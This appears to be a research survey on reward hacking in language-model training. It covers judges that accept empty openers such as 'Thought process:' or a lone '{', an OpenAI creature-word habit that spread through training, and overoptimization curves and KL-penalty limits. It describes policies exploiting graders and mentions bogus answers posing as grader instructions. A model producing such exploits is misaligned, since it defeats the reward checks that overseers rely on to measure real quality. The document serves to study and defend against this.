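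OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher average scores to the answers with those words. The figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

The habit spread beyond the answers OpenAI had rewarded. As mentions of goblins became more common during training in answers given under the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers given without them. OpenAI also reused some of the model's answers as examples for later training, and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. A model that learned the habit from a reward could therefore pass it on to a model that never received that reward. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also spread, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

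OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and even without the Nerdy personality it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. The evidence that the reward was the source is strong but circumstantial, because OpenAI did not report training a matching model without the reward. The company also did not specify whether an AI judge or another kind of reward model gave the scores.

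People noticed the goblins because the word was so out of place. A preference for a common phrase would be much harder to spot, so *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for hidden biases in judges. A large model rewrites wrong answers to add a feature the judge is suspected of favoring, and the bias counts as real if the judge then makes more mistakes. This method found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges, including preferences for novelty and for answers that match the source text exactly. On average, the rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points.

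Within the Qwen2.5 family, the search found 48 biases in the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and 19 in the 14-billion-parameter one. However, those in the larger judge raised its error rate by 10.1 points, compared with 4.5 for the smaller judge, which was already close to guessing. Some of the biases may be due to chance, because Lai and colleagues counted even the smallest increase in errors as a bias.

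## Stock opening phrases that judges accept as answers

Some judges accept empty answers, which a judge that favors long answers or bold type may still reject. Zhao and colleagues discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B to compare each answer with a reference answer. Partway through, Qwen2.5-7B's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

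Zhao and colleagues gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It replied with only "Thought Process:" to 94% of them. Most of the other replies were similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the replies correct, even though it had the right answers to compare them with.

### Ten replies with no content

Zhao and colleagues wrote ten replies that contained no answer to find out whether other judges had the same flaw. Four were a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They paired every reply with about 18,000 questions from five datasets, which ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general knowledge.

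The general-purpose judges received the question, the reply and the reference answer, and could write only YES or NO. Their instructions were to write NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so every YES to an empty reply was a mistake. The table gives the percentage of empty replies that five judges accepted, on average and for the worst combination of reply and dataset. The last column gives their accuracy on VerifyBench, a test that uses ordinary answers.

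| Judge | Empty replies accepted (average) | Worst case | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 94.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | 95.0 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | 95.7 |

A developer choosing a judge by its accuracy on ordinary answers would have seen almost no difference between Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o. Ordinary test sets contain few empty replies, so a judge that accepts most of those replies can still score well.

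Testing a judge on a single dataset could also miss the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty replies on one set of general questions but 28.2% on competition mathematics. OpenAI's o1 accepted 0.4% on competition mathematics but 17.6% on school arithmetic.

Banning the ten replies would not be enough. Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of sentences for ones similar to the English openers, and judges accepted several of those too. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." as an answer to half of the school arithmetic problems.

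### Judge size, reasoning and the hidden question

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest judge, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty replies, but its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with people's only slightly more often than chance. The 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter judges agreed with people much better but accepted far more empty replies. Acceptance fell at 7 and 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with people as well as the 72-billion one did, so the extra size added risk without improving agreement.

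Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest judges solve the problem themselves. Such a judge may then compare its own solution with the reference answer, find that they match, and write YES without properly considering the policy's reply. They had seen Claude 4 do this occasionally.

If that is the cause, hiding the question should help, because the judge then has nothing to solve. In mathematics, hiding it cut the share of empty replies that Qwen2.5-72B accepted from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, and from 54.0% to zero on competition problems. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%, so solving the problem can't be the whole explanation. Hiding the question also has a drawback outside mathematics, where a judge often needs it to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

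Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate of accepting the phrases from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. On school arithmetic, the smaller judge's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

This seems to conflict with Zhou's finding that a judge accepted far fewer wrong answers after writing its own solution, but Zhou's judge had no reference answer. Its own solution gave it something to compare with the policy's answer. A judge that already has the reference gains little from a second copy of the right answer, and may compare the two copies with each other.

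### A region instead of a slope

If a judge mildly prefers length, the score rises a little with each extra word, but a good answer still beats a bad one of the same length. An empty opener that the judge accepts earns the same full reward as a correct solution, so improving the answer earns nothing more.

A judge that accepts a stock opening phrase or a lone colon as an answer endangers a policy's abilities more than a judge that favors padding or the planted word "Certainly" does. A policy can exploit either of those preferences and still solve problems, but it stops solving them once it learns to reply with only a colon.

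The KL penalty offers little protection once the policy has found such a region. Suppose the reference policy writes an opener and then stops in only one answer out of a million. A policy that always does this pays a penalty of

β × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 × β

Zhao and colleagues used β = 0.01, which makes the penalty about 0.14 if a correct answer earns 1. If the judge accepts the opener on 90% of questions, the policy keeps 0.90 − 0.14 = 0.76. It would have to solve more than three-quarters of the problems to do better honestly. (They also rescaled the rewards during training, so this is only a rough guide.)

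When a judge accepts certain stock opening phrases as answers, the flaw has no effect on training until the policy happens to write one of them. Training can therefore look healthy for a long time and then fail quickly. A length bias, by contrast, affects training from the first step, because the policy's answers always differ in length.

### Judges that reason and judges that only decide

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, describe a failure of this kind that began with an attempt to improve a judge. Programs that check mathematics answers almost never accept a wrong one, but the programs they tested rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of unusual notation. The researchers therefore had a 1.5-billion-parameter judge recheck each rejected answer. A Qwen2.5-7B policy trained this way averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0%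 for one trained with the program alone.

Gains like this explain why developers use AI judges even for questions with definite answers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model, records a similar gain, averaging 2.0% over 450 training steps, from replacing a checking program with AI judges for science and mathematics questions.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned their judge on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. This improved the judge by the usual measures. It now accepted 62% of the correct answers that the program had rejected, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

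For about 450 steps, the rewards from the improved judge closely matched GPT-4o's verdicts on the same policy. Then the rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's verdicts became less favorable. The policy had begun to answer with a lone "{" or long strings of gibberish. In one case the reference answer was 0.3, and the judge's written reasoning interpreted the brace as the set {0.3} and treated that as equal to 0.3. Checking answers with the program first did not prevent this, because the program correctly rejected the brace, and rejected answers went to the judge.

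The same judge also failed on science questions. The policy scored 36.4% on a difficult science test before training with this judge and 35.9% after. Training with the checking program alone raised the score to 41.4%.

Huang and colleagues call this judge generative because it writes out its reasoning before it decides. They also tried xVerify, which they call discriminative because it gives a verdict without writing any reasoning. Over 550 steps, the rewards from a 3-billion-parameter xVerify judge stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy kept improving.

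In a separate test, Huang and colleagues gave judges 13 kinds of bogus answer, from gibberish to text posing as instructions to the grader. The xVerify judge accepted 0.4% of them, while the fine-tuned generative judge accepted 18.8%. Another generative judge, General-Verifier, accepted 7.7%, but the policies trained against it showed no sign of exploiting it.

Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons for xVerify's resistance: it writes no chain of reasoning that misleading text could disrupt, and training on right-or-wrong labels may teach a judge to ignore irrelevant features. The results from Zhao and colleagues favor the second reason, since most of their general-purpose judges also wrote only YES or NO and still accepted openers in large numbers. The most resistant judges in both studies had learned from labeled examples to give a verdict directly.

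The two studies' results for Qwen2.5-72B appear to conflict. It accepted only 1.2% of Huang and colleagues' bogus answers but 66.8% of Zhao and colleagues' empty replies. The bogus answers were different, but the main reason is probably that Huang and colleagues gave the question only to judges they had fine-tuned. They also found that fine-tuning made their own judge easier to fool, but the question may account for some of that difference, because only the fine-tuned version was given it.

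### Which flaw the policy finds first

Before fine-tuning, the judge in Huang and colleagues' experiments already accepted 24% of answers that consisted of a single symbol. Yet no policy exploited it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain this with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that use the phrase × share of those that the judge accepts

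Exposure is how many times per step the judge rewards the phrase at the start of training. It is zero for a phrase that the policy never writes, which fits the results with planted errors.

Empty answers are naturally rare. Lyu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter policy wrote one of their 14 kinds of bogus answer only 19 times in 174,760 tries, and it did not exploit the judge in 300 training steps. So the researchers fine-tuned copies of the policy to write each kind at a chosen rate. In the main experiments, bogus answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect in ordinary data.

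Twelve of the 36 main runs led to exploitation. In all 12, the first phrase to take over was the one with the highest exposure. In just six of them, it was also the phrase the judge accepted most often.

Lyu and colleagues then tested the idea with two phrases, which appeared in no more than 4% of the fine-tuning examples. In one run, the policy wrote the first phrase in 2.1% of answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The policy wrote the second in 0.6% of answers, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. With 256 answers per step, the exposures were about 3.3 and 1.4, and the policy exploited the first phrase. In all six runs of this kind, the phrase with the higher exposure took over first.

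Exposure predicts only what happens early in training. Once one phrase makes up most of the policy's answers, the policy can switch to another that the judge accepts more often, as long as it still writes that other phrase sometimes. This happened in three of the four runs where the judge accepted the lower-exposure phrase more often.

The amount of training also matters. Huang and colleagues' policy wrote 8,192 answers per step, 32 times as many as the policy in Lyu and colleagues' runs, so it had many more chances to find a rare flaw. Openers may also be easier to find than braces, since many ordinary answers begin with one and the policy only has to stop after it.

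The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. A bogus answer that the judge accepted received about 2.6 times as much advantage on these problems as on easy ones, where most of the other answers were also rewarded.

### Newer judges

The judges that Zhao and colleagues tested are old by 2026 standards. Lyu and colleagues also tested two models released that year on the same reference-based task, with the question hidden. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted "Thought process:" on only 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and it rejected the other 12 bogus answers every time. Lyu and colleagues estimated that it accepted bogus answers too rarely for a policy to exploit, and they did not train one against it.

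As a judge, Qwen3.6-35B accepted "Thought process:" as an answer on only 3.2% of problems but accepted a lone "{" on 84.7%. Someone who tested it only with the well-known "Thought process:" would have thought it safe. Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted that the policy would not exploit this flaw in the run where it had learned to write the brace only rarely.

These rates might be higher if the judges could see the question. Both models are open, and the most recent proprietary judge that Zhao and colleagues tested dates from May 2025, so neither study shows how often the leading proprietary models of late 2026 accept empty answers.

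### Teaching a judge to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues corrected their judges by training them on openings they should reject. They took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which typically restates what the problem asks for without solving any of it. They labeled all 20,000 as wrong, added them to 160,000 ordinary judging examples, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined set. None of the ten test replies appeared among the new examples.

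The repaired 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty replies, down from 12.6% for the original model. Most of the improvement came from the 160,000 ordinary examples, since a version trained on those alone accepted 1.1%. The truncated solutions mattered more for the worst case, which was 11.5% without them and 2.9% with them.

The repair did not make the judge too strict. Its agreement with people on ordinary answers was almost the same with and without the truncated solutions. Unlike a long answer, an opener with nothing after it is never a good answer, so a judge can always reject it without becoming less accurate.

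But Gupta and Joshi point out that Zhao and colleagues tested this repair only offline, on fixed replies. Training a policy against the repaired judge would have shown whether the policy could find other flaws. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that it might. When they blocked the phrase that a policy exploited first, the policy took only 10 or 20 steps longer to exploit another.

Some repairs to judges have worked during training. Gupta and Joshi describe *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026), which fine-tuned judges on phrases that had fooled them. The average number of wrong acceptances in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judges recurred. A new search still found phrases that the repaired judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

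A more general check can cover flaws nobody has listed. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to fill its output with increasingly complicated code until the judge accepted wrong work. The researchers added a task-independent check on the output's style, and the agent stopped exploiting the judge in later runs.

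## Where true quality peaks while the judge's score keeps rising

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far developers can optimize a policy before its answers get worse. This required far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model instead.

This gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, defined the correct score, so any disagreement with it counted as an error. Gao and colleagues had it score 100,000 pairs of answers and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

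The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter reward model chose the best of 10 answers, it picked "A sponge." From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado. It scored that answer much higher than the sponge, while the gold model scored it much lower. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole. The gold model scored the pothole even higher than the sponge, so it was not a perfect measure of quality either.

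### Where each curve peaks

Gao and colleagues found a formula for each method. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one.

best-of-n: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the formulas to the measured curves. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains wear off. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty, which was zero in these runs.

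Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results from at most 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β − β log d. The table uses constants invented for illustration.

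| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α / (2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / (4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is back to zero | α / β | exp(α/β) |
| Example constants | α = 1, β = 0.2 | α = 0.6, β = 0.2 |
| Peak in the example | d = 2.5, gain 1.25 | d = 7.4, gain 1.48 |
| Back to zero in the example | d = 5 | d = 20 |

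In KL divergence, which is d squared, true quality peaks at about 6 for best-of-n and about 55 for reinforcement learning. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so its peak comes at about 1,400 answers per prompt. True quality would fall back to zero only at about 200 billion answers, which nobody would sample by accident, but a reinforcement learning run can go well past its peak if training just continues.

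The example is based on a real difference between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence to reach the same quality, but peaked at a higher gold score. They advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard two methods have optimized.

Larger reward models raised the peak. For reinforcement learning, β shrank as the reward model grew, while α stayed about the same. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the gain at the peak. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

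True quality doesn't have to peak when the score is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis of best-of-n and similar methods in which quality could also keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the researchers found no simple formula for the improvement.

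Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the largest possible gain in quality is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is typically about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so no answer found through them can be better than the best of those. Moving the policy by a KL divergence of K also can't raise average quality by more than √(2K) standard deviations. The smaller of these two limits determines the result.

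Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M), used each to choose among up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest gold score it reached. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but fitted the larger reward models significantly worse. The pattern also held, with a looser fit, when a third of the preference labels were wrong.

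Adding data therefore helps only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by 40%. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which for best-of-n means choosing among about ten times as many answers.

The formula gives only a ceiling, so it doesn't show how fast quality falls if a developer optimizes too far. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies or use human ratings, and they leave both to future work.

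### When people do the rating

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had already measured a curve of this kind with human raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, trained policies against it with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with summaries that people liked less.

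A later version of the reward model was biased toward longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When an edit shortened the summary, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

ROUGE is a formula that measures how much of a summary's wording matches a reference summary. Optimizing ROUGE with best-of-n made quality peak sooner, and at a much lower level, than optimizing the reward models did. A shortage of comparisons can't explain this, because ROUGE isn't fitted to comparisons, so a fixed measure can be overoptimized too.

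Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, compared human feedback with AI feedback. They collected preferences between pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions from three sources:

- crowdworkers
- a pool of 13 simulated raters, made from different OpenAI models and prompts, with 25% of the choices flipped at random
- GPT-4 with a single prompt and no added randomness

Separate reward models were fitted to preferences from humans, noisy simulated raters, and GPT-4 alone, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model was optimized against each. The share of comparisons the model won rose and then fell with the human and noisy simulated preferences, but kept rising with those from GPT-4 alone.

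GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and scored the policies trained on them. If GPT-4 favored long answers too much, the policy would have learned to write them and GPT-4 would have rewarded them again. The rising curve therefore shows that the reward model had learned GPT-4's preferences well, but not that people would have agreed with GPT-4's scores or that AI feedback is safe from overoptimization.

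Dubois and colleagues had people judge one version of each policy. Before reinforcement learning, the model won 44% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model. Training on GPT-4's preferences raised this to 50%, and training on human preferences raised it to 55%. The model trained on the noisy simulated preferences won 43%. GPT-4's feedback was therefore useful, but with only one version of each policy judged, we can't tell whether human ratings had already peaked or would have peaked later.

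The noise mattered more than the variety of raters. When Dubois and colleagues removed the random flips but kept all 13 raters, the fall disappeared. In a separate test of four levels of noise, 25% was the lowest that produced a fall.

### Recent evidence from people

Human-rated curves from 2025 and 2026 appear to be scarce. The closest is in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026), which had GPT-4o score summaries that several people had already rated, then gave more weight to those GPT-4o scored higher. At a KL divergence of 0.10, the weighted average of the human ratings rose by 0.068 points.

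Choi and colleagues also prove that for small changes the gain must be close to

A × √KL + B × KL

This is Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A is proportional to the covariance between the judge's scores and the human ratings, divided by the spread of the judge's scores. B corrects for the effect of shifting weight toward the top-scoring texts. If A is positive and B is negative, the gains start to shrink.

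But the curve covers very little optimization. Choosing the better of two answers has a KL divergence of 0.19, nearly twice the largest value Choi and colleagues checked. They also trained no policy against GPT-4o, so the curve doesn't reflect any new habits a policy might learn.

User reactions in a real product are another possible gold standard, though not always a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training Meta's assistant partly on a reward model that predicted whether users would react with a heart. Two versions gave this reward weights of 0.1 and 0.3. In a test with at least a million prompts per version, they received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than a version without the reward. Their scores from a separate helpfulness model fell by 4% and 16%. Some answers also included goodbyes for no reason, because messages like "bye, sending love!" had often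 received hearts.

This training had not yet reached a peak when measured by hearts, but it had made the assistant worse at both weights when measured by the helpfulness scores. Whether a curve has a peak, and where, therefore depends on which gold standard the researchers choose.

### Fitted reward models and prompted judges

Many of a fitted reward model's mistakes come from a shortage of data. Suppose only 12 of its training comparisons involve poems, and in 9 of them the rater happened to choose the poem with a title. The raters don't care about titles, but the reward model may learn to score titled poems higher. It will then do so every time, which turns random error in the comparisons into a consistent error in the reward.

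This probably explains how noise made quality fall in AlpacaFarm, even though random error mostly averages out when a judge grades each answer afresh. Dubois and colleagues likewise suspect that inconsistent raters lead to a worse reward model. More comparisons would help, because with 1,200 poems instead of 12, chance would almost never produce such a large majority for titles.

A prompted judge has no such sample. If it favors poems with titles, the preference comes from its general training or its instructions, and collecting more comparisons doesn't change it. The findings about the amount of data, including the log M in Aouad and colleagues' formula, therefore don't apply. The limit set by K still applies, because it depends only on how far the policy moves and how much the quality of its answers varies.

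Developers can also refit a reward model to comparisons of the policy's latest answers. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrank with each round of refitting, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. The nearest equivalent for a prompted judge is to rewrite its instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes one project in which six rounds of rewriting, checked against experts' labels for 54 collections of code, failed to fix the judge. The process had fitted the judge to ten of the cases and not to human judgment in general. Other judges may be easier to correct. Developers could instead fine-tune the judge on comparisons, but that would make it partly a fitted reward model, with the same need for data.

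Lambert describes a check that separates the two kinds of error. Developers split their comparisons in half, fit one reward model to each half, train against the first model and measure progress with the second. If the first model has learned by chance to prefer titles, the second probably hasn't, and the gap between their scores will show it. But if the raters favor long answers, both models will learn that preference and the check will miss it. For the same reason, splitting GPT-4's comparisons in half would never reveal GPT-4's preferences.

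True quality also rises and then falls when the judge is an AI, at least a weak one, as Plesner and colleagues showed in an experiment with a small judge of Python programs.

The exact shape of the curve may not carry over. A fitted reward model's score has no upper limit, and in Gao and colleagues' runs it kept growing roughly in proportion to d. The scores from a judge that grades from 0 to 9 have to level off.

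With a large prompted judge, the fall in true quality may also come later if, as Gao and colleagues think, the main cause is answers unlike the reward model's training data. Such a judge has been trained on far more varied text, so fewer answers should be unlike its training data. This is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require a quality curve based on human ratings.

### What a KL penalty limits

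A judge's fixed preference can do harm even if the policy writes nothing unusual. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers open with a compliment, and training makes every answer open with one but changes nothing else. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is then log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If only a tenth of the reference answers opened with a compliment, it would be log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

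A habit that starts in half of a model's answers can become universal with little KL divergence. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9, which is enough to make eight such habits universal if they are unrelated. Making a one-in-a-million phrase universal takes 13.8, so a KL penalty is much better at keeping out strange answers than at stopping common habits from spreading.

Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty helps. Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that it didn't change a policy's gold score at a given KL divergence. It did raise the proxy reward at that divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores, so they used no penalty in their other runs. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, though training may take more steps to reach that divergence. Both may be right in different settings.

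The penalty did not prevent overoptimization in AlpacaFarm. Dubois and colleagues applied it throughout training, but the policy's win rate still peaked after 40 to 80 of the 390 steps.

A low KL divergence doesn't show that training is safe either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small study of legal questions in which the trained model began using more citations, more legal jargon and more words. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, while KL divergence rose only from 0.001 to 0.007. Training software often reports KL divergence per token. If these figures are per token, the total for a 300-token answer at step 45 would be about 2, still less than the 2.3 needed for a habit that appears in one in ten answers to appear in all of them.

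### Rare but enormous errors

The KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain piece of gibberish once in a billion answers, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points when ordinary answers score about 0. A policy that writes the gibberish once in a thousand answers and is otherwise unchanged has an average score of about 10, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.013.

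*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen whenever the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Because there is always a more extreme error to exploit, a policy can reach any average score with no gain in quality, at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

If the judge's errors are instead light-tailed and unrelated to quality, weakening the penalty raises quality, without limit if quality has no upper bound.

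Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a Llama model looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it would have added far more KL divergence than the gain in score justified. They did not search every string, so they can't rule out others that would raise the score with less divergence.

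A judge with a fixed scale can't cause this kind of failure. If the highest grade is 9, writing gibberish once in a thousand answers adds at most 0.009 to the average. The policy would have to write it often to gain much, and the KL penalty would then be substantial. Capping a fitted reward model's scores gives the same protection.

Quality still fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though the errors had light tails. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors were related to quality. In their example, the errors average zero at every level of quality. The judge scores unusually good and unusually bad answers correctly, but makes large random errors on the middling two-thirds. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and these errors have a standard deviation of 2, answers that score at least 1 have an average quality of 0.74. Answers that score at least 3 average only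 0.34, because most of them are middling answers that the judge happened to overrate.

A judge can therefore make true quality peak and then fall without favoring length, compliments or any other feature of style. It only has to be less reliable about some answers than others, as it might well be if it recognizes excellent and terrible answers but guesses about the rest.

### Stopping early

Since the gold score rises before it falls, developers can stop training at the peak. To find the peak, they need a gold standard and have to measure against it often enough during training.

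*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) trained 15 versions of a social chatbot against reward models fitted to human preferences, and tested the later ones on real users. On prompts from users, the reward model rated version 12's answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But people who used the chatbot used it 2.9% less. On prompts from the company's internal chats, the same kind of comparison favored version 12 only 43.7% of the time.

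The developers then decided to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally at about 60%. The next three versions followed this rule, and use of the chatbot grew again. Under this rule, an unusually high score is a warning. But the rule is based on one bad version, and usage doesn't directly measure the quality of a chatbot's answers.

Stopping early also does little about habits that are already common when training starts. By the covariance rule, a trait that half of the answers have at the start spreads fastest then. Compliments or bold type could take over while the answers are still getting better in other ways, and the version with the best overall quality would have the habit too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the general point that limiting optimization doesn't repair an unreliable reward, and recommends combining limits on the policy with changes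 to the reward.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could train copies of one policy on open-ended requests, each against one of three rewards: a prompted judge, a reward model fitted to that judge's comparisons, or a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. They would use no KL penalty, train well past the point where developers normally stop, and save ten versions from each run. People would then compare each version's answers with the original policy's, without knowing which was which.

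With 2,500 comparisons for each version, the uncertainty in a win rate is about 1 percentage point, so a fall of 3 points from the peak would be just large enough to detect. The whole experiment needs 75,000 comparisons, which would cost about $22,500 at the price Dubois and colleagues paid ($242 for 805). Lambert puts the price of a human preference in 2026 at a dollar or more, which would bring the total to at least $75,000.

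The raters would need checking too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's ratings of identical content ranged from one end of the scale to the other, and recommends asking them again to find the items on which their answers are unstable. People also have biases, and the crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm chose the longer answer 62% of the time. The researchers should therefore count words, compliments and bold type in all of the answers, and have experts check the facts in some of them.

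If a shortage of data is the main cause of overoptimization, human ratings should keep rising under the prompted judge after they have started to fall under the model fitted to imitate it. Fitting that model to more of the judge's comparisons should then delay the fall. If the judge's own preferences are the main cause, ratings should peak under the prompted judge too, and more comparisons would only make the imitation copy the judge's mistakes more closely. Ratings might also never fall in a run of realistic length. Overoptimization would then be a minor worry for judges of that quality, even if the trained model opened every answer with a compliment.

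## Whether stronger judges, reasoning judges and rubrics avoid the problem

Some evidence suggests that better judges help. Quality peaked higher when Gao and colleagues used larger reward models, and judges trained to reject empty answers almost stopped accepting them.

Sometimes an ordinary judge is good enough. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes training models on factual questions such as trivia. People checked 200 answers, half from before training and half from after, and no judge had accepted an answer that they rejected. One of those judges was Qwen2.5-72B, which had accepted two-thirds of Zhao and colleagues' empty replies. The check was too small to rule out an error rate of a few percent, since only the wrong answers among the 200 could reveal a wrongful acceptance. Short factual answers are also much easier to grade than essays or medical advice.

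### Judges that grade without reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested judges on open-ended requests. They had gpt-oss-120b, their gold standard, grade about 164,000 answers, and trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict its grades directly. These judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. At intervals during the policy's training, the small judge and gpt-oss-120b graded its answers to 1,000 new prompts.

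Most policies eventually received the top grade of 9 from the judge that trained them. By then, gpt-oss-120b's grades had fallen badly for every policy. With larger training judges, these grades fell later and usually peaked higher first, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. Adding a KL penalty when training with that judge did not help either, at any of four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1.

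Rubrics also failed to stop policies from exploiting the 14-billion-parameter judge. gpt-oss-120b wrote a separate rubric for each prompt, and the judge used these rubrics both when it was trained to grade and when it graded the policies during their training. With rubrics, the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

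### Judges that reason first

Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its grades. They then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate grades, though this mainly stopped the judges from producing garbled output.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' grades from gpt-oss-120b rose along with those from the training judge. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who saw only these scores would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem. (A 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge only made the decline less severe.)

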